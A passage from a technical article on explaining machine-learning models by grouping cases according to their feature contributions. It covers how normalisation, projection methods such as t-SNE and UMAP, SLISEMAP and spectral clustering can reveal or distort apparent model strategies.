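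These choices give different results for the eight cases. The table also includes slopes, which here are the changes in the output when one feature goes from 0 to 1. The last two columns give the distance from 1,1,1 to the neighbour with the same rule (1,1,0) and to the one with the other rule (0,1,1).

| Version | Variance by rule | Variance by outcome | Distance, same rule | Distance, other rule |
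|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0% | 46% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Signed, normalised by case | 0% | 49% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Signed, normalised by feature | 0% | 47% | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Absolute | 67% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Slopes | 50% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.41 |

Normalising by case breaks the tie in favour of the neighbour with the same rule. Normalising by feature favours the other neighbour, because s has the smallest contributions overall and scaling them up makes a difference in s count for more.

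Absolute values look best in this table, but they place 1,1,1 and 1,0,0 at the same point even though the model gives them opposite outputs. That may not matter to an insurer who wants to know which applicants the model judges on the same grounds. But if the insurer wants to know why the model rejects people, they will want to distinguish features that counted against an applicant from those that counted in the applicant's favour.

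A good compromise is to keep the signs but analyse one outcome at a time. Among the four cases with output 1, the split by rule accounts for 69% of the variance of the signed contributions. *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records* similarly finds its groups from the signed contributions of 3,016 hospital patients who fell and whom the model had flagged as at risk, so a split between high and low predictions cannot dominate the result. Lapuschkin and colleagues also looked for strategies within one class of image at a time.

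Some researchers treat agreement with the outcome as a sign of quality. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) clusters 2,000 people from a census by their feature contributions to find those with similar reasons for a high income. It evaluates the contributions by how well the clusters explain the variance of the model's output. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) applies the same test and finds that KernelSHAP needs far fewer clusters than LIME. By this standard, splitting the eight cases by rule would be worthless, because half of the cases under each rule have output 1. The test also favours methods that obey the sum rule, which LIME's coefficients need not do. LIME's poor result therefore does not show that it is worse at separating rules.

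### Does the strategy belong to the model or to the analyst?

In the example, the groups changed with each version of the contributions, even though the function f stayed the same. The choice of reference cases has a similar effect. *The Explanation Game* (2019) explains a bicycle-hire prediction of about 210 by comparing it with five groups of reference cases. The time of day contributes +140 relative to a group whose average prediction is 28, but −247 relative to a group whose average is 375. The number of groups was arbitrary, and using more groups made the explanations more precise but less concise.

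Collaris and colleagues accept that many different explanations of a prediction can be equally valid by the usual tests, and their earlier tool for explaining single predictions let data scientists choose the one that fits their knowledge of the field. This makes sense when several explanations are equally accurate. It is risky when finding strategies, because an analyst who adjusts the settings until the groups look sensible may end up with a map that reflects their own expectations.

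Still, some groupings are better than others. The statement "When s = 1, changing b never changes the output" is true of the model however the analyst prepares the contributions, and anyone who can run the model can check it. The analyst chooses what kind of similarity to look for, but that choice doesn't affect whether the model responds the same way throughout a given group. A group of cases becomes a credible strategy when it leads to a statement of this kind that passes the check.

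Rai and colleagues apply this approach to language models. They score how much each internal connection contributes to an answer, keep only a list of the highest-scoring connections, and cluster the examples by these lists. They treat each cluster as a hypothesis about a mechanism. To test it, they find a circuit for each cluster and check which examples that circuit can account for. As a control, they repeat the procedure with random groups.

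For the seven pairs of task variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction, the clusters largely separated the two variants. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly accounted for different variants, compared with two of seven for random groups. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of groups themselves, because an automatic criterion produced too many. So clustering can find strong differences in mechanism, but a cluster is weak evidence until someone tests it.

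### Separate strategies or gradual change

The eight cases contain a sharp switch, but many models have none. If s can take any value between 0 and 1, the same model computes a weighted average of a and b. The formulas for the contributions still hold when the average of s is ½. As s rises, the contribution of a grows smoothly while that of b shrinks, so there is no point at which one strategy ends and the other begins.

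The type of model affects how sharp the boundaries are. In Lin and Fukuyama's experiments, the contributions from a single decision tree formed many small groups that matched its leaves, while a boosted ensemble produced fewer, larger groups. On the Alzheimer's data, the ensemble showed several subgroups within each diagnosis. A neural network showed a continuous progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease, and the cognitively normal people lay apart from it. When Lin and Fukuyama coloured the network's map by the ensemble's subgroups, members of the same subgroup still lay near one another, but no gaps separated the subgroups.

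The two models were about equally accurate, at 93% and 91%, so accuracy can't be used to decide which picture is better. The comparison is imperfect because the network could use only the 737 people with complete records, while the ensemble used all 2,422. Still, it suggests that at least some of the separate groups came from how trees divide the data rather than from separate kinds of patient.

Rai and colleagues found gradual change in a language model's internal mechanisms too. They gave the model a list of objects in boxes and asked it what a particular box contained. Of all the connections in either of two circuits for neighbouring positions in the list, 60% to 76% were in both. This overlap fell steadily with distance, to 41% for the first and eighth positions. Any boundary between strategies would therefore be arbitrary, even though the circuits for the two ends of the list could look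 like two strategies.

### XpertAI: strategies for ranges of a predicted quantity

Models that predict a quantity, such as a price or an age, raise a further difficulty. What makes a wine excellent rather than good may differ from what makes it drinkable rather than bad. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024), in *XpertAI*, therefore divide a model's strategy into sub-strategies for different ranges of its output. They cut the output y into slices of width τ and add a unit called a range expert for each slice, numbered from zero:

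z_m = min(max(y − mτ, 0), τ)

The range experts add up to the original prediction, provided it is not negative. For example, with τ = 25, a prediction of 60 becomes 25 + 25 + 10. An attribution method explains each expert separately, so every feature has one contribution per expert. Users can combine experts to answer a specific question, such as why a prediction is above 50 rather than why it is above 0.

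The slices can reveal effects that a single explanation hides. Letzgus and colleagues trained a network to predict the ratings of about 1,700 Spanish red wines. In an ordinary explanation, price was by far the most important feature for excellent wines. The range experts showed that price mattered mainly for distinguishing decent wines from poor ones. It hardly mattered for distinguishing excellent wines from good ones, where the other features, such as year, body and acidity, together mattered much more.

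In another experiment, a network estimated people's ages from photographs. For people it estimated to be over 77, the expert for the highest ages gave the mouth a negative contribution, which was not visible in the ordinary explanation. Letzgus and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of the faces with the same parts of an average, younger face. Replacing the eyes lowered the estimated age, as expected, but replacing the mouth raised it for many of the people.

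These results support the explanations, but it is doubtful that the slices are strategies in Collaris and van Wijk's sense. An excellent wine passes through all three slices, so a sub-strategy is not reserved for one group of cases. The user also sets the width of the slices before seeing any contributions.

Whether a model has different strategies for different ranges of its prediction can depend on the attribution method. For example, the linear model f = 2x₁ + x₂ predicts 3 when both features are 1, and 0 at the baseline, where both are 0. If we cut this prediction of 3 into three slices of width 1, the Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ are ½ and ½ in the lowest slice, 1 and 0 in the middle slice, and ½ and ½ in the highest. The model seems to ignore x₂ in the middle range, although it applies the same formula everywhere. Integrated Gradients, one of the two attribution methods that Letzgus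 and colleagues used, avoids this error. It gives ⅔ and ⅓ in every slice because it follows the prediction along a straight path from the baseline.

Better explanations do not show that the slices have the right boundaries either. Letzgus and colleagues placed images of the digits 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 1, with each digit covering about a third, and trained a network to predict each image's position. They then tried dividing the scale into three, five, six and nine equal slices. The range experts predicted the effect of hiding pixels better than ordinary explanations did in every case, including five slices, where the boundaries do not match the digits. Letzgus and colleagues suggest choosing boundaries from knowledge of the field or from changes in the network's internal activity. There is more reason to attribute boundaries to the model if they are found from its activity.

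## Projecting contributions onto a two-dimensional map

The contribution vectors of a model with 12 features are points in a 12-dimensional space, which we cannot view directly. Every projection onto a plane loses information, and projection methods differ mainly in which information they lose.

### What a flat picture loses

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest method in common use. It finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and plots each case by its position along the two. The resulting map preserves as much of the points' variation as a flat projection can.

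Even a linear projection such as PCA can make groups appear that are not in the original vectors. In the previous section's example, the model outputs a if s = 1 and b if s = 0. A two-dimensional PCA map of the eight cases' three-dimensional contribution vectors preserves 88% of their variance. In three dimensions, the four cases with output 1 form a chain from 1,1,0 through 1,1,1 and 0,1,1 to 0,0,1, with three links that are each 0.35 long. On the map, the middle link is still 0.35 long but the outer two shrink to 0.19, so the chain looks like two pairs. The pairs happen to match the model's two rules, but the wider gap between them exists only on the map.

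With PCA, the analyst at least knows how much variance the map leaves out. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 specialists, reports that two components captured 49% of the variance in a dataset of mouse brain cells but less than 7% in a collection of 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs. The PCA map of the paragraphs was a blur. The two most popular alternatives, t-SNE and UMAP, are therefore designed only to keep each case near its closest neighbours, not to preserve all distances.

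### How t-SNE places the cases

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) describe t-SNE, which dates from 2008, in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. In this section, c_i is the contribution vector of case i, and y_i is its position on the map.

1. For each case i, turn the distances to all other cases into probabilities: P(j|i) = exp(−‖c_j − c_i‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖c_k − c_i‖² / 2σ_i²).
2. Choose each σ_i so that the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread, equals log₂ of a number that the user sets, the perplexity.
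3. Average the two directions to get one affinity per pair: P_ij = [P(i|j) + P(j|i)] / 2n, where n is the number of cases.
4. Compute the affinities on the map: Q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹.
5. Move the dots, a little at a time, to reduce the mismatch Σ P_ij log(P_ij / Q_ij).

At a perplexity of 30, the probabilities for each case are as spread out as if it had 30 equally likely neighbours. To keep the perplexity the same for every case, σ_i is larger in sparse regions.

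The mismatch in step 5 penalises some errors far more than others. If two cases have an affinity of 0.01 but the map gives them 0.001, the pair adds 0.023 to the total. If the two numbers are swapped, so that the map puts unrelated cases close together, the pair's term is −0.002. This error still increases the mismatch indirectly, because the map affinities must add up to one and other pairs therefore receive less. As a result, t-SNE gives the most weight to keeping neighbours together.

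### How UMAP places the cases

UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced in *UMAP*, first builds a network of neighbours and then draws it. For each case i, it finds the k nearest neighbours and gives each a weight:

w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d(c_i, c_j) − ρ_i) / σ_i)

Here d is the distance between two contribution vectors and ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. The method chooses σ_i so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. It then combines the weights in the two directions into w_ij = w(i→j) + w(j→i) − w(i→j)·w(j→i), which is the probability that at least one of two independent links exists.

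On the map, the corresponding weight is v_ij = 1 / (1 + a‖y_i − y_j‖^(2b)), and UMAP looks for positions that minimise

Σ [ w_ij log(w_ij / v_ij) + (1 − w_ij) log((1 − w_ij) / (1 − v_ij)) ]

The first term pulls linked cases together and the second pushes unlinked cases apart. In practice, the program repeatedly picks a linked pair, moves the two dots closer, and pushes one of them away from a few randomly chosen cases. De Bodt and colleagues also describe t-SNE as a balance of attraction and repulsion. UMAP's attraction is stronger than t-SNE's, which makes its clusters more compact.

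The constants a and b come from the minimum distance setting, which controls how tightly dots can pack together. McInnes and colleagues regard this setting as essentially aesthetic, so how dense a group looks depends partly on taste. The neighbourhood size k matters more. Small values bring out fine detail, while large values bring out the broad layout. Small values of k also made random unevenness look like structure in a sample of points drawn at random from a solid cube, which contains no groups.

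### The StrategyMap and the data map

StrategyMap, the central view in Collaris and van Wijk's StrategyAtlas system, applies this kind of projection to contribution vectors. An analyst can compare it with a data map, which projects the same cases by their input values. Two groups of cases can be separate or mixed on either map.

| | Separate on the data map | Mixed on the data map |
|---|---|---|
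| **Separate on the strategy map** | The model treats two kinds of case differently, or applies one rule to very different inputs | The model distinguishes cases that look alike overall |
| **Mixed on the strategy map** | The model makes little use of what distinguishes the groups | No sign of different treatment |

The upper right combination is the most informative because a data map would never reveal these groups. It can easily arise when a model uses one feature to switch between rules. The data map is based on distances between cases. If a table has 20 independent features on the same scale, that feature accounts for only 5% of the average squared distance between two cases, but its effect on the contributions can be much larger.

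A data map would put two of Samek and colleagues' concrete samples close together if they had similar recipes and ages. A strategy map would put the sample with too little cement, partly offset by slag, near other samples with that pattern of contributions, even if their recipes differed in ingredients that hardly affect the prediction.

Contributions also avoid a problem with units. De Bodt and colleagues warn that changing a feature's unit, say from metres to millimetres, can strongly change the geometry of the data. A map of the concrete data therefore depends on how the analyst weighs a day of age against a kilogram of cement. Contributions are all in the unit of the prediction, here strength, so they can be compared directly, although normalising them by feature means the analyst is again choosing how to weigh the features.

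These interpretations assume that the maps are faithful. Projection can distort either map, so two groups that look separate on the strategy map may overlap in the original contributions, and two groups that look mixed on the data map may be separate in the original data.

### Distances between groups and sizes of groups

No more than three groups can all be equally far from one another on a plane, so a map of four equally different strategies must show some of them as closer together than others, whatever the method.

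t-SNE and UMAP add a distortion of their own. Once two groups are far enough apart, the affinity between their members is practically zero, whether the real distance is large or enormous. No attraction then connects them, and where they end up depends on repulsion and on where they started. De Bodt and colleagues state flatly that distances between clusters on such maps do not indicate the distances in the original data, and they advise leaving tick marks off the axes so that nobody tries to measure them.

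The size of a group on the map is just as unreliable. Suppose the contribution vectors in one isolated group are ten times as spread out as those in another with the same shape. t-SNE makes σ ten times as large for the first group, so the factor cancels and both groups have the same internal affinities. A strategy that the model applies uniformly can therefore look as spread out on the map as one that varies a lot from case to case.

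Researchers often ignore these limits. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers that present tools for visual data analysis in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*. They sorted the uses of projections into seven tasks and used earlier experiments to judge which methods suit each. By this standard, t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters. They are unsuitable for judging distances between points or between clusters, the density of clusters, or how well the known classes separate, for which PCA is better.

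In the review, 75 papers used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, often for tasks they don't suit, and 44% of all the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Three of 12 interviewed researchers who use projections said they chose UMAP because reviewers might criticize an alternative. The study counts mismatches between method and task, so it doesn't show how many conclusions were wrong. About half of the uses of PCA were also mismatched, so avoiding t-SNE and UMAP would not solve the problem. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. It also found that they use projections both to find hypotheses and to confirm them, in ways that may lead to spurious interpretations.

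### Clusters that look stronger than they are

To find strategies, we mainly need the map to show the right groups, even if their positions and sizes are wrong. Bergam and colleagues describe earlier proofs that t-SNE separates clusters on the map if they are compact and far enough apart in the data. But they proved that the converse is false, so clusters that are separate on the map may not be separate in the data.

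In step 1 of the method, adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies each term exp(−‖c_j − c_i‖² / 2σ_i²) by exp(−C / 2σ_i²). This factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the probabilities do not change, and neither does the map.

However, the constant can make a large difference to the data. Suppose there are two groups, with a distance of 1 between members of the same group and 3 between members of different groups. The silhouette score, a standard measure of how well clusters separate, is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a case's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score here is 0.67, out of a maximum of 1. Adding 100 to every squared distance turns the distances into 10.05 and 10.44, and the score drops to 0.04. t-SNE draws the same picture of both datasets,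 even though the groups are obvious in the first and barely exist in the second.

Bergam and colleagues prove that such an impostor exists for any dataset and any degree of weakening, at every perplexity. They also built one for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and its t-SNE map was practically indistinguishable from the original map. The impostor's UMAP map had the same clusters as the original's, but in different positions.

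An exact impostor may need almost as many dimensions as there are cases, so a strategy map is less likely to mislead in this way when the model has few features. With 12 features, at most 13 contribution vectors can all be equally far from one another. The risk grows with the number of features. If hundreds of features each make a small, irregular contribution, together they add roughly the same amount to every squared distance, much like the constant C. It helps that t-SNE can find real groups despite this noise, but the map does not show whether a group accounts for most of the variation in the contributions or a small fraction of it.

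Both methods can also break up a continuous range. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 20,300 cells from lab-grown brain tissue of different ages, which form a gradual progression. UMAP and especially t-SNE split them into separate clusters, while two methods designed for continuous structures showed the progression. In genetic data, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster rather than between the two. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) cites a project to sequence the genomes of a million Americans, which drew criticism for a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race. The plot's well-defined clusters were an artefact of the method.

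If a model shifts gradually from one rule to another, a strategy map might still show two separate islands, with the intermediate cases placed on one or the other. A gap between two islands is therefore weak evidence that the model switches sharply between rules.

### Rare strategies and isolated cases

A strategy that a model uses for only a few cases may not show up as a separate group on a map. Suppose a model treats 10 of 1,000 cases differently from the rest, and the t-SNE perplexity is 30. Each of the 10 has only 9 fellow members, too few to spread its probabilities as widely as the perplexity requires. If the other 990 cases are all equally far away, each member has to assign about a sixth of its probability to them, which links the group to the rest. UMAP with k = 15 can keep the group separate, because each case's weights need to add up to only 3.9, and 9 fellow members can supply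 that.

A smaller perplexity also solves this, but small neighbourhoods make both methods more likely to show random unevenness as structure. An analyst looking for rare strategies should therefore make several maps with different neighbourhood sizes and check any small group against the original contributions.

Single odd cases are harder to see. In UMAP, the nearest neighbour has a weight of 1 however far away it is, and t-SNE likewise gives every case a minimum total affinity. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for large datasets, the gap between an outlier and the other points on a t-SNE map cannot exceed about 3.3 times the width of those other points, even if it is a million times their width in the data. In practice, this ratio was seldom above 0.2. When they mapped 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the ordinary transactions, while PCA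 kept most of the frauds apart.

This seems to contradict Jeon and colleagues, who consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding outliers, based on an experiment in which people identified outliers more accurately with these methods than with PCA. Both results can be true, since a case can lie visibly outside a cluster on the map without appearing as extreme as it is. But outliers can also vanish altogether, as in the fraud data, so an analyst should look for unusual cases in the contribution vectors, or at least add a PCA map.

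### Starting positions and unstable maps

t-SNE and UMAP each minimise a mismatch that has many local minima, arrangements that no small movement of the dots can improve. Different starting positions can therefore lead to different maps. Modern programs start from an informative layout, such as a PCA projection or a simple drawing of the neighbour network, which makes the result more stable.

Small changes in the data can have the same effect. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were equally far apart and changed the squared distances by about 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE produced very different pictures. They also prove that every picture t-SNE can produce can come from points that are almost equally far apart. In another experiment, t-SNE clearly showed two clusters among 400 points in 2,000 dimensions. When the researchers added one point at the average of the others, it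 became the nearest neighbour of most of them, and the two clusters disappeared from the map. UMAP was less sensitive to a single point, but adding several could still change the shape of its clusters.

The obvious precaution is to make the map several times with different random starts. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* confirms that clusters and outliers may change between runs on some datasets, and recommends showing this instability to the analyst. A group that disappears in the next run is suspect. On other datasets, the projections are extremely stable but overfit noise, so a group that reappears in every run may still be an artefact.

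### Measuring the distortion

Two widely used measures compare each case's neighbours on the map with its neighbours in the original space. Trustworthiness penalises intruders, which are neighbours on the map that are not neighbours originally:

T(k) = 1 − 2 / [nk(2n − 3k − 1)] · Σ_i Σ_{j∈U_i} (r_ij − k)

U_i is the set of intruders among the k nearest neighbours of case i on the map, and r_ij is the original rank of j among the neighbours of i. An intruder that was originally the 500th nearest neighbour therefore lowers trustworthiness more than one that was the 12th. Continuity uses the same formula with the two spaces exchanged, so it penalises original neighbours that are no longer close on the map. Both measures equal 1 if the neighbourhoods match perfectly. On a strategy map, low trustworthiness means that a group may contain cases with quite different contributions, and low continuity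 means that the map may have split a group.

These measures depend only on the order of the distances. Adding a constant to every squared distance leaves that order unchanged, so an impostor with hardly any clusters gets exactly the same scores as the original. The measures also don't reveal the false gap on the PCA map of the eight cases, because every case's nearest neighbour on the map is also one of its nearest neighbours in three dimensions. To measure how strongly groups separate, the analyst has to use the distances themselves, for instance by computing the silhouette score from the contribution vectors rather than from positions on the map.

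De Bodt and colleagues scored maps by the fraction of each point's ten nearest neighbours they preserve and by the correlation between distances on the map and in the data. Across four datasets, t-SNE preserved the most neighbours, while PCA and a related distance-preserving method had the highest correlations. They add that absolute scores are hard to interpret because nobody knows how good a map of a given dataset could be.

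A perfect score is often impossible. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) cites an earlier theorem about all possible patterns of which points are neighbours. Nearly all patterns on n points need at least n/15 dimensions if two points are to be close exactly when they are neighbours, which is 67 dimensions for 1,000 cases. The paper's own theorems allow some overlap between the distances of neighbours and those of non-neighbours, but the required number of dimensions still grows with the logarithm of n, even for many patterns with clear clusters. Contribution vectors are not typical in this sense, however, because those of a 12-feature model fit into 12 dimensions by construction. The theorems therefore do not determine how much a particular strategy map distorts.

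That has to be measured for each map. A further check is to shuffle each feature's contributions among the cases and project the result. Shuffling destroys any pattern that involves several features, so any islands that remain come from a single feature or from the projection. De Bodt and colleagues also recommend comparing several methods and settings, running further computation on the original data rather than on the two map coordinates, and using other means to test every hypothesis that a map suggests. For strategies, that includes grouping the cases before projecting them, so that the map only displays the groups.

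### SLISEMAP: learning the map and the explanations together

A strategy map takes finished explanations and arranges them. Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki (2022), in *SLISEMAP*, compute both at once. Each case i gets a position on the map and a linear model g_i, and the method looks for an arrangement in which the linear model of each case also works for its neighbours on the map. For a complex model f that predicts a number, the loss is

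L = Σ_i Σ_j W_ij (g_i(x_j) − f(x_j))² + λ Σ_i Σ_m |b_im|

W_ij = exp(−D_ij) / Σ_k exp(−D_ik)

D_ij is the distance between cases i and j on the map, so W_ij is large for close neighbours. The squared term is the error of case i's linear model on case j. The last term penalises large coefficients b_im, which keeps the linear models simple. For classifiers, the method replaces the linear models and the squared error with versions suited to probabilities.

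The search proceeds in rounds:

1. Place the cases by a PCA of the input values.
2. Adjust all positions and coefficients together to reduce the loss, keeping the overall radius of the map fixed.
3. Move each case to the part of the map whose linear models suit it best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

Step 3 is meant to escape local minima. It was tested on 400 artificial cases, each following one of three linear formulas. With this step, 92% of a case's neighbours on the map followed the same formula as the case, compared with 38% without it.

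In a toy example, Björklund and colleagues drew 99 cases with four random features and defined the model's output as the largest of the first three. The data have no groups, and a PCA map shows only a cloud. SLISEMAP finds three clusters, one for each feature that can be the largest, and the linear model in each cluster returns that feature. The clusters have the same range of outputs, so SLISEMAP separates the cases by rule rather than by outcome. The signed contributions of the eight cases could not do this.

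If two of the three features are tied for largest, the case fits two clusters equally well. In a real dataset of Boston house prices, several cases also suited more than one part of the map. SLISEMAP places each case in only one part, but the analyst can reveal the ambiguity by colouring the map by how well every linear model fits a chosen case. Most linear models for the Boston data gave extra rooms a positive effect on the price, but those in one cluster of industrial areas with high property tax gave them a negative effect. Björklund and colleagues suggest that the tax makes large homes less desirable there, which is plausible, but the coefficients alone cannot establish it.

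They then tested the method on four complex models, with these results:

| Data | Cases × features | Error, SLISEMAP | Error, one linear model for all | Good fit, all cases | Good fit, nearest fifth of the map | Seconds, SLISEMAP | Seconds, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 404 × 13 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 35% | 84% | 18 | 168 |
| Air quality | 1,000 × 11 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 27% | 76% | 111 | 438 |
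| Spam | 1,000 × 57 | 0.16 | 3.10 | 23% | 91% | 278 | 1,927 |
| Higgs | 1,000 × 28 | 0.05 | 1.19 | 28% | 85% | 239 | 492 |

The errors are for each linear model on its own case. The two "good fit" columns give the share of cases that SLISEMAP's linear models predict well, and the figures for the nearest fifth come from a separate set of runs. A typical linear model predicts most of its neighbourhood well, but only about a quarter to a third of all cases. This supports interpreting areas of the map as regions where one simple rule holds. SHAP also has almost no error, but that follows from the sum rule and is little evidence of which method explains better.

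For comparison, Björklund and colleagues fitted linear models to data maps, made from the input values by PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and other methods. On the 400 artificial cases, at most 40% of a case's neighbours on these maps shared its formula, hardly better than the 33% expected by chance. On the spam data, the error was at least ten times SLISEMAP's. The experiment confirms that a data map is a poor guide to what a model does, but it does not show whether SLISEMAP is better than a strategy map made from contributions.

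Contributions and SLISEMAP may well give different results for a linear model. In the earlier example, contributions separated the 20-year-old and 80-year-old customers, but SLISEMAP would give both groups the same linear model, which shows that there is only one rule. The groups could still look separate on the SLISEMAP map because the dots' starting positions come from the input values. If one linear model fits every case perfectly, the prediction errors are zero wherever the dots lie, so nothing in the loss moves them from those positions. The analyst therefore has to compare the linear models as well as the positions.

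The number of clusters also depends on the radius set for the map. With a small radius, all cases are neighbours and share one linear model. With a large radius, each case has hardly any neighbours, and the map breaks into many small clusters whose linear models may fit only noise. Björklund and colleagues found values between 3 and 4 suitable for all their datasets and use 3.5 by default. This is a reasonable compromise between accuracy and generality, but the number of clusters it produces may not be the number of strategies the model has.

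SLISEMAP's main practical drawback is its running time. Each evaluation of the loss compares every linear model with every case, so doubling the number of cases quadruples the computation. SLISEMAP is generally about ten times slower than the projection methods, but that excludes the time needed to compute the contributions they project. On each of the four datasets in the table, computing these with SHAP took longer than running SLISEMAP.

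For large datasets, Björklund and colleagues run the method on a sample and add the remaining cases one at a time without moving the others. On most of their datasets, a few hundred cases were enough for the added cases to fit as well as the original ones. But this is the average fit, and a random sample of 300 would contain only about three examples of a strategy that the model uses for 1% of cases. Björklund and colleagues suggest speeding up the method by representing many cases with a few prototypes or by using random subsets in each step. In *Using Slisemap to interpret physical data*, Seppäläinen, Björklund and colleagues (2023) applied the method to models trained on physics and chemistry data and found that it helped to extract meaningful information about them.

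## Finding groups of cases that the model treats alike

Because projection can distort a map, it is safer to look for groups in the contribution vectors themselves. Clustering programs do this, but each uses its own definition of a group, and many return groups even when the data contain none.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues designed SpRAy, short for Spectral Relevance Analysis, to search large collections of relevance maps for unusual strategies. In their experiments, it handles one class of image at a time:

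1. Compute a relevance map for every image with LRP.
2. Shrink the maps to one size by adding up the relevance inside each cell of a grid. With a 20 × 20 grid, every image gets a contribution vector of 400 numbers.
3. Link each map to its k nearest neighbours. The entry w_ij of the matrix W is 1 if i is among the neighbours of j or j among those of i, and 0 otherwise.
4. Count the links of each map, d_i = Σ_j w_ij, place these counts on the diagonal of a matrix D, and form the graph Laplacian L = D − W.
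5. Sort the eigenvalues of L from smallest to largest and look for a sudden jump, called an eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the suggested number of groups.
6. Assign the images to groups with a standard clustering program, using the eigenvectors of L as coordinates.
7. Inspect the images and relevance maps in each group.

K-means is a common choice for step 6. It places a given number of centres, assigns each case to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats the assigning and moving until nothing changes.

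Lapuschkin and colleagues set the number of neighbours to log(n), or about six for 300 images. They also normalised L so that classes with different numbers of images could be compared. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results, as did weighting the links by distance.

### Why zero eigenvalues count groups

An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers v, one per case, that L merely multiplies by a constant λ, the eigenvalue. For any list v,

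vᵀLv = Σ w_ij (v_i − v_j)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of cases. If λ is zero, the left side is zero, so every term on the right must be zero too. Linked cases therefore have the same number, and so does everyone who can be reached from them through a chain of links. The numbers can differ only between groups that have no links to each other. If there are three such groups, we can choose three numbers freely, which gives three independent eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero. The number of zero eigenvalues is therefore exactly the number of disconnected groups.

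Real groups usually have some links between them. Suppose there are four cases in two pairs, with a link of weight 1 inside each pair and a weaker link joining one member of each pair:

| Weight of the joining link | Eigenvalues of L |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.10, 2, 2.10 |
| 1 | 0, 0.59, 2, 3.41 |

The weak link raises the second eigenvalue slightly above zero, but the jump to the third still indicates two groups. If that link is as strong as the others, the four cases form a chain and the jump is less distinct.

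Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate the same effect with samples from four bell curves centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the groups do not overlap and exactly four eigenvalues are zero. At 0.4, the four smallest eigenvalues are no longer all zero, but a clear jump follows them. At 0.8, about 11% of a group's cases lie past the midpoint to a given neighbour, and the jump has disappeared. The combined curve still has four slight peaks at this standard deviation, so groups can exist without a jump.

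The criterion worked well for choosing which classes to inspect. Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the 20 classes of a photo collection by their second-smallest eigenvalue, since a low value suggests that the relevance maps almost fall into separate groups. For the classifier that relied on source tags, horses ranked first and boats second, with a noticeable gap before the third class, and the classifier turned out to use questionable strategies for both. The relevance maps of most other classes formed a single well-connected cloud.

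For the horse images, the eigenvalues jumped after both the third and the fourth, so even this successful example did not give one obvious number of groups. The eigenvalues also gave little sign that the same classifier recognised aeroplanes partly by empty sky, which was easier to see on a t-SNE map. If a model uses a cue to varying degrees in most images of a class, the images that depend on it may not form a separate group.

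### SpRAy on the eight cases

The eight-case model, which outputs a if s = 1 and b if s = 0, shows what the graph adds. Splitting its eight signed contribution vectors by rule explained none of their variance. Now link each vector to its nearest neighbours, including ties. The result is two separate chains, one for each output:

- output 1: 1,1,0 – 1,1,1 – 0,1,1 – 0,0,1
- output 0: 1,0,1 – 1,0,0 – 0,0,0 – 0,1,0

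The eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 2. The two zeros correspond to the two outputs, but the largest jump comes after the fourth eigenvalue. Dividing the cases into four groups cuts each chain in the middle, where s changes from 1 to 0, so each group contains the cases with one output and one rule.

This success is partly luck, because the method would cut any chain of four equally spaced cases in the middle, whether or not the model changed its rule there. Longer chains are less likely to mislead in this way. For a chain of 100 cases, the first five eigenvalues are 0, 0.0005, 0.0020, 0.0045 and 0.0080, which are all close to zero but rise without a sudden jump. An analyst who only counted the eigenvalues near zero would find several groups in one continuous range.

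### Merging similar Shapley values

In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg and colleagues used hierarchical clustering to group cases by their Shapley values. This method starts with every case in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until only one is left. The analyst can choose how many groups to use and see which smaller groups make up a larger one.

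Groups based on Shapley values explained more of the variation in the predictions than groups based on an older method for trees, both on census data and in a model of cognitive scores in Alzheimer's disease. But groups can explain the predictions well without matching the model's rules.

Early merges can also affect all later groups, because the program never separates cases it has merged. Among the eight cases, 1,1,1 is equally close to 1,1,0, which follows the same rule, and 0,1,1, which does not. If the program merges 1,1,1 with 0,1,1 first, the two rules do not appear as groups at any later stage. Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties are not, and small errors in the estimated contributions can determine which cases merge first.

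### Global Attribution Mapping

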